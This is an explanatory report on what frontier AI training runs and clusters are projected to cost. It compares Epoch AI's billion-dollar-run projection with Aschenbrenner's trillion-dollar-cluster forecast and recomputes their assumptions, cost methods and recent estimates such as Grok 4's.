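# The trillion-dollar training cluster: what frontier AI training is projected to cost, and the capital and lead times it would need

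## What is being counted: training runs, clusters and lead times

AI companies build their most capable models by running tens of thousands of specialized chips for months, and the cost has risen steeply since the mid-2010s. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), working at Stanford University and the research group Epoch AI, projected that the largest single training run would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast the cost of a training cluster, the installation on which such runs take place. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expected a single cluster to cost over a trillion dollars by about 2030.

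If capital or construction time limits the computing power that developers can get, it probably also limits the pace of AI progress to some degree. Training with more computing power, electricity and data has consistently produced better systems, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". Better algorithms and data also let developers reach the same ability with less computation, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls software progress. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI therefore expect slower growth in computing power to slow both scaling and software progress.

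### How a training run uses a cluster

A large language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers. During training, software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how far its predictions were from the actual text, adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, and repeats the process with the next batch. A *training run* is this whole process from beginning to end. Developers make many small experimental runs, but cost estimates usually refer to the final run, which produces the released model. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its time, and usually one of those that took the most computation to train. A *frontier lab* is a company or division that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

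No single chip could finish the work in a reasonable time. Most of the calculations can run in parallel, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* notes, so developers divide them among thousands of chips, which must exchange results throughout the run. A *training cluster* is a set of chips with links fast enough for this exchange, together with the servers, cooling and building around them. Cottier and colleagues assume that networking between servers accounts for 19% of the hardware's purchase price.

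OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a cluster that outside analysts estimate had about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. After the run, the same cluster could train another model or serve customers. Most of the disagreement over what training costs is about how much of the hardware's cost to count toward a single run.

### The units

AI researchers use *compute* to mean both computing power and the number of calculations a task takes. They count these calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) per second, but real training runs achieve only part of that. Edelman and Ho calculate that a thousand H100s working for two months at 30% of their peak would complete on the order of 10²⁴ FLOP.

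Companies use many kinds of chips, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (calculations with low-precision numbers) by the H100's. Each Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The ratio is based on specifications, and performance in actual use can differ.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, and outsiders often have to infer the number from spending or electricity use. A *gigawatt* is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear power plant. According to Quartz (2026), Epoch AI expected the first five AI data centers of at least that size to come online in 2026. An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but the equipment around the chips roughly doubles the power draw, so a gigawatt can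 support about 700,000 of them.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical data center cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for everything else, including cooling and electrical equipment, the building, labor and land. At that price, a trillion dollars would pay for about 23 gigawatts.

Spending of this kind is *capital expenditure*, or capex, which is spending on assets that last for years. *Amortized cost* is the share of an asset's purchase price assigned to one use of it. Suppose a company pays $100 million for hardware with a useful life of five years, and a training run uses it for three months. The simplest method spreads the price evenly over the five years, so the run's amortized cost is one twentieth of the price, or $5 million, although the company needed the full $100 million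 before it could start.

*Lead time* is the time from the decision to build something to its use. Edelman and Ho count from when a project for a new AI model is planned to when the model is deployed. They concede that the end points are fuzzy. For a chip factory, they count from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for it to somewhere between the first chips and full production. This vagueness matters little for the differences that concern them, which are large. Renting a modest number of chips takes almost no time, while they estimate that a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years. Lead times matter to capital because cautious investors want to see what one round of spending earned before they pay for a bigger one, so they wait longer when each round takes longer to build.

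### What GPT-4 cost

OpenAI and Google do not disclose exactly what their models cost to train (Fortune, 2024), so every figure for GPT-4's training cost is an outside estimate or a passing remark. The published figures differ by a factor of twenty.

| Figure | What it covers | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Value that the hardware lost during the final run, plus electricity | Judging whether the model earned back what the run used up |
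| $90 million | Value that the hardware lost over the whole development, with experiments and failed attempts | Judging how much hardware use a new model requires |
| About $100 million | Rent for the chips during the run | Pricing the same chip time for a customer who owns nothing |
| "More than" $100 million | Unknown: a remark by OpenAI's chief executive | Checking that the other figures are roughly the right size |
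| About $500 million | The whole cluster, with building, power and upkeep | Judging how much capital it takes to train at this scale |
| $800 million | Purchase of the chips, servers and network | Judging how much the hardware alone takes up front |

The $40 million and $90 million figures are estimates by Cottier and colleagues, who count only the value that the chips lose during a training run. Neither figure includes salaries. For the four models whose development they examined in full, including GPT-4, hardware made up 47–64% of the total cost and research staff made up most of the rest. At those shares, with $90 million of hardware, GPT-4 would have cost roughly $140 million to $190 million to develop.

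The $100 million that people often quote is, in Aschenbrenner's account, roughly the rent for the chips over about three months. Three months on 25,000 chips is about 55 million chip-hours, which would cost $100 million at nearly $2 an hour but only $55 million at the $1 an hour he uses elsewhere. Cottier and colleagues find that estimates based on public rental prices are, on average, about twice as high as those based on amortized cost. They think the rental estimates overstate what frontier labs pay, since the labs mostly own their hardware or have private agreements for it.

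Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the other source of the number. TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reported that when he was asked at an MIT event whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, he said it had cost more and did not elaborate. He may have meant rent, or the whole project including salaries, so his answer is not evidence for either method of estimating.

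Aschenbrenner thinks the rental figure is the wrong one for his purpose. A company that wants one of the largest clusters in the world can't rent it for just three months, and it also needs the chips for trial runs, failed runs and models other than the flagship. He therefore estimates what the cluster cost to build, in two ways. The first prices 25,000 A100s at $1 per chip-hour for two to three years. The second treats them as equivalent to 10,000 H100s at about $25,000 each, then doubles the resulting $250 million because chips are about half the cost of a cluster. Both methods give roughly $500 million.

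Cottier and colleagues estimate $800 million, or $32,000 per chip, even though they leave out the building. Aschenbrenner's figure is $20,000 per chip. Theirs is higher because they start from the earliest server price they could find, while his rental rate and his conversion into H100s both give a lower value for the same machines. Without an invoice to check against, outsiders can't be much more exact than "between $500 million and $800 million". OpenAI did not have to pay that sum itself, since the cluster was part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. But someone had to pay it before training could begin, and who paid makes no difference to whether enough capital exists.

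By Cottier and colleagues' figures, the hardware for GPT-4 cost twenty times as much to buy as the final training run cost in amortized terms. The ratio varies with the length and timing of the run, but at the same ratio, a billion-dollar run in 2027 would need about $20 billion of hardware. The two forecasts differ by a factor of a thousand, but a factor of about twenty comes from comparing the amortized cost of a run with the purchase price of hardware. Only the remaining factor of fifty is forecast growth between 2027 and 2030.

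### Four sums, and what a trillion dollars refers to

The cost of a run and the cost of a cluster are easy to confuse with two larger sums. The first is the value of a lab's *compute stock*, all the AI chips it can use at a given time for training, experiments and serving customers, whether or not it owns them. As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity from cloud companies, including *hyperscalers* such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which own very large data centers. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind cannot use a large portion of Google's chips because Google rents them to other firms or needs them elsewhere, so its compute stock is smaller than Google's. The second sum is the total of a lab's *compute commitments*, its contracts to buy or rent capacity over future years. When a lab rents, these payments cover electricity, maintenance and the owner's profit as well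 as chips, some of which have not been made yet.

People have used the phrase "a trillion dollars" for three of these four sums. Aschenbrenner means a single cluster. Edelman and Ho also write of a "trillion dollar cluster", which would arrive around 2030 on current trends, or around 2035 with longer lead times. But they extrapolate one lab's compute stock, starting from the more than $15 billion of compute they credit to OpenAI in 2025, and they say their argument applies most directly to a lab's overall stock and less directly to the size of training runs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has come close to a trillion dollars in contracts. It reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, in a filing of November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

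Another trillion-dollar figure covers the whole AI industry rather than a single lab. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) put the industry's capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion per year, for chips that many companies share.

A lab with a trillion-dollar cluster to itself would have a compute stock worth at least a trillion dollars. But a lab could also hold a trillion dollars' worth of chips across dozens of sites, use a large part of them to answer customers' requests, and never link more than a fraction of them for one run. Edelman and Ho point out that a lab whose total stock is growing slowly can still enlarge its training runs quickly for a year or two by giving training a bigger share of its chips. If a trillion-dollar cluster cost twenty times as much as a training run on it, as GPT-4's did, the run would cost about $50 billion.

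Contract totals are even further removed from the cost of a single cluster. Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045, when the chips of 2027 will be long obsolete, so the full sum will never be invested in data centers at one time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported on an earlier version of the filing, in which the company estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion of compute payments outside the stated total. With those included, Anthropic's expected payments exceed a trillion dollars, while a one-gigawatt data center, the size that first became available in 2026, costs tens of billions.

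## What past training runs cost, and the billion-dollar projection

The forecast of a billion-dollar training run by 2027 extrapolates from past costs. Cottier and colleagues estimated what the largest models since late 2015 had cost to train, and nearly all of those figures are reconstructions. They then measured how fast the costs rose and projected the same growth forward from GPT-4.

### How to estimate the cost of one run

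Cottier and colleagues' preferred method starts with the earliest purchase price they can find for the chip. If that price is for a bare chip, they multiply it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. If it is for a whole server, they divide it by the number of chips inside and apply only the network multiplier.

Then they estimate how much of that value was left when the run began. Chips lose value mainly because better chips come out, so Cottier and colleagues set the rate of loss equal to the historical rate of improvement in performance per dollar, 0.14 orders of magnitude per year. At that rate hardware keeps about 72% of its value after one year and 52% after two. The cost of the run is the value that the chips lose while it lasts:

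*cost of run ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32*

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours. The 0.32 is the yearly loss of value (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10). The formula treats this loss as linear because most runs last only weeks or months.

The calculation for GPT-4, in rounded figures, works as follows. Nvidia released the A100 in May 2020, and Cottier and colleagues allow three months for delivery. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so if the run took three months, the chips had been available for about 1.75 years when it began. By then a chip that originally cost $32,000 was worth about $18,000. The run used about 55 million chip-hours, or 6,300 chip-years, and 6,300 × $18,000 × 0.32 (the annual depreciation rate) is about $36 million. Electricity accounts for most of the gap between that and the published $40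 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate the electricity cost by multiplying the chip-hours by the servers' rated power, the share of that power that chips draw in practice (75% for Nvidia's), an allowance for cooling, and the average industrial electricity price for the year.

On average across the frontier models, 44% of the cost of a final run goes to the AI chips, 29% to the rest of the server, 17% to the network between servers and 9% to energy.

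The second, much simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by what a cloud company charged per chip-hour at the time. Cottier and colleagues use the price for a three-year contract even for short runs, because the quotes they requested from cloud companies were well below the public list prices.

Only two models had enough cost data to check both methods against actual training costs. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, records 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 per hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gives $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from the same year, the project's budget and energy records imply about $1.2 million, between an amortized estimate of under $1 million and a rental estimate of $2 million. This is a weak test because both models were small even then, but the amortized estimate was too low both times.

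The third method covers the whole development of a model, and Cottier and colleagues applied it only to GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They multiply the computing for the final run by a factor that accounts for experiments, failed attempts and evaluation, with a median of 2.2 and a 90% range of 1.2 to 4. To add the cost of research staff, they count the contributors listed for each model (284 for GPT-4), assume that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of a full-time job on it, and price a full-time year at a median of $330,000, including equity. Staff make up 29–49% of the total and energy only 2–6%. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million, but staff's share of the total hardly changed because the number of contributors grew more than tenfold.

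Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, at 49%, partly because its estimated hardware cost is low. Cottier and colleagues put its final run at $30 million, less than GPT-4's, though it used more than twice the computation. Google trained it on its own TPU chips, which it does not sell, so they have no market price. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a TPU v4 costs about $2,200 to manufacture and that an equivalent Nvidia chip is priced at about $12,100, and they use a value in between, about $5,200. If they had used the higher price, Gemini Ultra would have replaced GPT-4 as the most expensive run in their sample.

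These figures are rough. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the true amortized cost of a run on ordinary AI chips could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4 times their figure. Most of this uncertainty comes from the price of the chips and the number of chip-hours. The assumed depreciation rate matters less, since roughly doubling it raised costs by an average of only 30%.

### From $40 million to $1 billion

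Cottier and colleagues studied every model that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at its release between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the training costs and found that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 per year, or 0.38 orders of magnitude. The first version of the paper, which Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) summarized in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, used 45 models and gave a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1 for the growth rate. The latest version uses 41 models and gives a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Some of the narrowing comes from the switch from a 95% to a 90% interval.

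The growth rate is similar under most methods. Costs based on rental prices rose 2.5 times per year, and the purchase cost of the hardware rose at the same rate. Only excluding models trained on Google's chips changes the estimate much. Without them, Cottier and colleagues get about 3 times per year, based on 22 models.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost an estimated $40 million to train, so a billion-dollar run would cost 25 times as much. The number of years needed to reach that cost is the logarithm of 25 divided by the logarithm of the annual growth factor. At 2.4 times per year, it takes 3.7 years, until November 2026, which the paper rounds to "the start of 2027". At the low end of the interval, 2.0, it takes 4.6 years, until November 2027, and at the high end, 2.9, it takes three years, until March 2026.

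The 20-month interval covers only the uncertainty about the growth rate, and the starting cost is less certain than that. If GPT-4's run cost four times the estimate, or $160 million, the cost of a run growing 2.4 times per year would have reached $1 billion in April 2025. If it cost 0.3 times the estimate, or $12 million, the date would be April 2028. "By 2027" is therefore the middle of a range about three years wide, even if the trend continues exactly.

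The method doesn't explain why costs should keep rising at the old rate. In 2024, Fortune reported on an earlier Epoch AI projection of this kind, which put the purchase cost of training hardware at $140 billion by 2030. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called that projection "a naive extrapolation based on historical data".

### The costliest runs of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI has continued the paper's list of training run costs. The table shows each model that set a new cost record, with costs in 2023 dollars.

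| Model | Developer | Released | Computation (FLOP) | Cost of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | Google | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | $200,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind | October 2017 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | $600,000 |
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI | December 2019 | 6.7 × 10²² | $4 million |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | November 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | $5 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million |
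| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million |

The record cost of a training run has risen in jumps. It barely changed in the three years between OpenAI Five and GPT-3.5, then rose eightfold within four months. We therefore can't conclude from a year or two of little change that the trend has ended, or from one very expensive model that it has sped up.

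xAI's Grok 4 is the best-documented training run near $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s running for a little over three months. Renting that much computing at about $2 per chip-hour would cost $490 million. The amortized method, including 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, also gives $490 million, although the two methods usually differ by a factor of two. The least certain input is the number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's often vague public statements about Grok 4 and its predecessor.

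If training costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 per year from GPT-4, a run in July 2025 would have cost about $300 million. Grok 4 cost more than that. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, costs grew by a factor of nearly three per year, just above the top of Cottier and colleagues' interval.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, probably cost a little less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives roughly $400 million. The run would have cost more than $1 billion only if all three numbers were at the top of their ranges, which gives about $1.2 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in mid-2024 that some models then in training cost "more like a billion" dollars (Shibu, 2024, *How Much Does It Cost to Develop and Train AI?*). Outside estimates for the models released over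 the following year are about half that, but he did not say which costs he was counting.

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less computation than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times the computation of the one before, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to keep up that pace. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run of that size would have cost almost exactly a billion dollars, and it might have been the first to reach that amount.

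Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how developers train models. *Pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict text, used to take about a hundred times as much computation as *post-training*, which later shapes how the model answers and solves problems. From about September 2024, new methods of *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that spent $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI had neither the time nor the data to apply the new methods at the scale of GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller model.

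There are no comparable figures for 2026. As of September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Dror Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*, which draws on Epoch AI's database, put the record cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. Epoch AI's list of costs has no figure for GPT-5 or any Claude model, including Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful line.

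What companies could afford is easier to judge. A billion dollars at $2 per hour buys 500 million H100-hours, about twice what Grok 4 took. The largest data center in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and could supply those hours in two weeks. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At least one developer probably spent a billion dollars on a final run in 2026, but no outside analyst has documented one. Labs may also choose smaller runs than they can afford, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

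Whether the billion has already been reached depends on what counts toward it:

| What counts toward the cost | Costliest documented case | Past $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware value lost in the final run, plus electricity | Grok 4, about $490 million | Not in any published estimate |
| Rent for the final run | Grok 4, about $490 million | Not in any central estimate |
| All computing for the model, including experiments | Grok 4, about $0.6 billion to $2 billion | Probably, in 2025 |
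| Purchase of the hardware | GPT-4.5, about $1 billion to $2.5 billion for the chips alone | Yes, in 2024 |

The third row applies Cottier and colleagues' factor for experiments to Grok 4, giving a median of $1.1 billion before salaries. The fourth row assumes GPT-4.5's chips cost $25,000 each. The 2024 projection was about the first row, and its date of around the start of 2027 has only just arrived.

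### Why the evidence has thinned

Cottier and colleagues could often start from a developer's own paper, which gave the number of chips and the length of the run. Developers of the leading closed models now mostly don't publish that information, so analysts use indirect methods. For Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI worked backward from the model's scores on standard tests to the computation its training had probably taken, and marked the result as low-precision. This is a poor basis for estimating cost, because if a lab has found a way to reach the same scores with less computation, the method will overestimate how much it used.

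Anthropic has disclosed one training cost, "a few tens of millions of dollars" for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was one of the most capable models of early 2025. The company's statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published on his blog, added that future models would be much bigger. Relatively small training runs like this were common among the best models. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of them used less than three times GPT-4's computation, while the computation used for the very largest models grew about fivefold per year. Some of the largest, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller rivals. Cottier and colleagues' trend follows the most compute-intensive models, which since 2024 have often not been the most capable.

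Reinforcement learning has also made it harder to say where a run begins and ends. A developer can pre-train one base model and then build several products on it through separate rounds of post-training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, count the shared base only once. Counting it in full for each product would give a higher cost for the same work. Epoch AI raises the harder case of a large model that writes the practice material for a smaller one, where the cost of training the large model arguably counts toward the smaller one as well.

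Converting FLOP to dollars has also become less reliable. Analysts divide a run's total FLOP by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiply by the chip's hourly price. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15–35% of their theoretical peak in pre-training and much less in reinforcement learning, where the model spends most of its time producing attempts. As the share of reinforcement learning grows, the same number of FLOP costs more, and estimates that use the old conversion will be too low.

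Because there are few new runs to measure, cost projections rely more on growth rates for computation. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times per year, up from the 2024 estimate of 2.4. The new figure is consistent with two other trends on the same page. Training computation for frontier language models has grown 5 times per year since 2020, and the performance that a dollar buys has grown 1.49 times per year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4 times per year. Growth of 3.5 times per year from GPT-4 would have put the first billion-dollar run in October 2025, but no developer has reported one from that time.

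### Do cheap models refute the trend?

The Chinese lab DeepSeek stated in the technical report on its V3 model of December 2024 that the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. GPT-4, a weaker model released less than two years earlier, cost around $100 million by the same kind of accounting. One objection to the billion-dollar projection is that nobody will need to spend that much on a run if good models can be this cheap.

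The DeepSeek figure leaves out all the experiments that came before the final run. Two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the models the companies released, and found that final runs made up about 23% of research computing at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. For OpenAI in 2024 the share was about 10%. A lab that quotes only the cost of its final run may be leaving out three quarters or more of its research computing costs.

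Followers can also save on experiments by learning from the leaders. Some methods spread through papers and rumors, and a lab can train its model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If imitation explains the followers' low costs, those costs depend on someone else having paid for the earlier experiments. Denain and Wu found inconclusive evidence of this in their data. MiniMax used a larger share of its computing for final runs than OpenAI did, as expected of a follower, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

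But training costs could keep rising even if every cheap model were as cheap as claimed. Software progress quickly lowers the cost of a given level of ability. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times per year, depending on the level. A lab can use such gains to build the same model for less or a better one for the same money, and competition pushes it toward the better one. According to Epoch AI, models that anyone can run on a personal computer match the frontier in less than a year, so a lab that stops improving its models soon has little to sell that customers can't run themselves.

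GPT-5 is the strongest example for the objection, because a leading lab took the savings on its own flagship model. But OpenAI's total spending on research computing still rose the same year, from about $5 billion to $9 billion by Epoch AI's rough estimate. A lab also can't keep saving this way for long. Post-training was cheap to expand because it was about 1% of the total, but by one estimate it grows tenfold every four months. After eight months at that pace, it would cost as much as pre-training, and further expansion would be expensive. This is why Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next generation to take more computation than GPT-4.5.

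Cheap models could still end the trend by reducing labs' revenue. So far, demand has grown as prices fell. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, September 2026) reported that a price war was increasing the use of AI, though possibly at the expense of profit margins. A lab that spends a billion dollars on a training run has perhaps a year to earn it back before free models catch up, and less if methods improve faster.

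## How the trillion-dollar projection was calculated

Aschenbrenner's forecast in *Situational Awareness* starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4 and multiplies computing power by about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. Computing power therefore grows tenfold every two years, so each row of his table has ten times as many chips as the row above. He calls the figures "rough back-of-the-envelope calculations".

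| Year | Growth since GPT-4 | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 10 times | 100,000 | Billions | 100 megawatts | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 100 times | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | The Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 1,000 times | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | A small or medium-sized US state |
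| 2030 | 10,000 times | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | More than 20% of US electricity production |

### The assumptions

The growth rate comes from the historical trend in training computation, counted from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. Aschenbrenner applies this rate to the number of chips, which works only if future runs last about as long as GPT-4's and use their chips about as efficiently. A rough check supports his end point. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* found in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. A hundred million H100s running at 30% of peak would finish such a run in about eleven weeks.

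He assumes one kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent in every row. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 1.4 kilowatts for an H100 with the equipment around it, so he is allowing for some gain in efficiency.

He starts his cost calculation with the $50,000 per H100-equivalent from his GPT-4 estimate, and assumes half of that is for the chip itself. He took that share from an analysis in which the H100s were about 40% of a large cluster's cost, or about 50% excluding the cost of capital.

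He also assumes that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 35% per year, which is faster than his own evidence suggests. He thinks it rose at most 1.5-fold in the two years between the A100 and the H100, or 22% per year. He reads Epoch AI's data as showing less than a tenfold gain over the previous decade, or under 26% per year, and he expects progress to slow if anything. He justifies the 35% by saying it "would give us the 1T cost", which suggests he worked back from a round trillion dollars.

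### Recomputing the cost

Aschenbrenner doesn't write out the arithmetic, but his assumptions are enough to reproduce it:

*cost in 2030 = starting cost × growth in computing power ÷ growth in computing power per dollar*

GPT-4's cluster cost $500 million, so a cluster with 10,000 times as much computing power would cost $5 trillion at 2022 prices. Eight years of 35% annual gains in computing power per dollar would cut that by a factor of 11, to about $450 billion.

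Starting from the 2024 row gives a higher answer. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at $50,000 each costs $5 billion, so 1,000 times as much computing power would again cost $5 trillion at that price. Only six years of gains remain before 2030, which lower the cost by a factor of about 6, to about $830 billion. The two answers differ because both starting points price an H100-equivalent at $50,000, so the 2024 starting point includes no improvement since 2022.

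Both estimates fall slightly short of $1 trillion, but this delays the date by less than a year. Costs grow about 2.3 times per year (3.2 divided by 1.35), so the higher estimate reaches $1 trillion in late 2030 and the lower one in mid-2031.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of training runs grows by a factor of 2.4 per year, which is almost the same rate, so the projections of a billion-dollar run and a trillion-dollar cluster largely reflect the same trend. A billion-dollar run at the start of 2027 would use $20 billion of hardware. If that hardware cost also grows by a factor of 2.4 per year, it would reach about $470 billion by August 2030.

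### Which assumptions matter most

The table below changes one assumption at a time, starting from the $450 billion estimate.

| Change | Cost of the 2030 cluster |
|---|---|
| None | $450 billion |
| Computing power grows 2.5 times per year (0.4 orders of magnitude) | $72 billion |
| Computing power grows 4 times per year (0.6 orders of magnitude) | $2.9 trillion |
| A dollar buys 20% more computing power each year | $1.2 trillion |
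| A dollar buys 50% more computing power each year | $200 billion |
| GPT-4's cluster cost $800 million | $730 billion |
| Chips are 39% of a cluster's cost | $580 billion |
| An H100-equivalent draws 1.4 kilowatts | $450 billion, but the cluster needs 140 gigawatts |

The growth rate matters most because it compounds over eight years. A difference of a tenth of an order of magnitude per year, which is hard to detect in a few years of data, changes the projected cost by a factor of six. Measured by release dates, the record for training computation grew by a factor of about 3.9 per year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, faster than Aschenbrenner assumed. Using Epoch AI's latest growth rates, 5 times per year for training computation and 1.49 times per year for computation per dollar, the projection would be $8 trillion for a single cluster, which hardly anyone expects.

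Tech Jack Solutions reported in 2026 that Epoch AI put the rate of price improvement at 37% per year, close to Aschenbrenner's assumption and well below Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 49%. Over eight years, using 49% instead of 37% roughly halves the projected cost.

The starting cost and the chips' share matter much less, since an error in either carries through to 2030 without growing. The 39% in the table is the investment firm Bernstein's estimate, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

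Other projections from similar trends also fall below a trillion dollars. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* put the investment needed for the largest models of 2030 at hundreds of billions of dollars. The $140 billion projection that Sevilla called naive was lower still. It assumed that costs would triple every year, but it probably started from a lower cost. Counting back from $140 billion at that rate gives $64 million for 2023, which is closer to estimates of what GPT-4's training run cost than to the price of its cluster.

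All these calculations show what a trend implies if it continues, without giving evidence that it will. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a trillion-dollar cluster in 2030 would be followed by a $30 trillion cluster in 2034, roughly the yearly output of the US economy. In Meyer's *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (2024), Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the same point about hardware costs, which on the trend could pass US output around the mid-2030s. "At some point you will hit the limits," he said. The trend has to end eventually, but we can't tell from these calculations whether it will end before or after clusters reach a trillion dollars. Aschenbrenner argues separately that revenue, electricity and chip production could support the growth.

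### A trillion dollars would need less power than he thought

The cost and power columns are inconsistent. A 10-megawatt cluster costs $500 million in the 2022 row, or $50 billion per gigawatt, while a 100-gigawatt cluster costs $1 trillion in the 2030 row, or $10 billion per gigawatt. The price per gigawatt falls fivefold because Aschenbrenner assumes that chips get cheaper for eight years but still use one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

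Actual prices have not fallen like this. In late 2025 Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia's figure was $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia was probably looking ahead to later chips, which would make each gigawatt more expensive. New chips do more calculations per watt as well as per dollar, so a gigawatt supports more computing power but doesn't get cheaper. Aschenbrenner had already mentioned rumors of a one-gigawatt cluster in Kuwait with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or only 0.7 kilowatts each, which suggests this increase in computing power per gigawatt.

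At $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, a trillion-dollar cluster would draw about 17 to 29 gigawatts, or 3–6% of US electricity production, compared with more than 20% in the projection. A 100-gigawatt cluster would cost at least $3.5 trillion. Aschenbrenner expected developers to respond to a breakthrough in efficiency by using the same power for more computation, but they would need several times as much money to do so.

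He also left open whether the power has to be in one place. He writes that finding the electricity becomes much easier if developers can spread a training run over a hundred sites.

### World investment

Aschenbrenner projected the world's total investment in AI computing separately, because a trillion-dollar cluster would be only part of it. Companies also need chips to serve customers, and several may build giant clusters at once. By his account, Meta had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters in 2024. TSMC, in the last column, is the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips.

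| Year | Annual AI investment | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | Power as share of US electricity production | Share of TSMC's 2024 advanced capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | Tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
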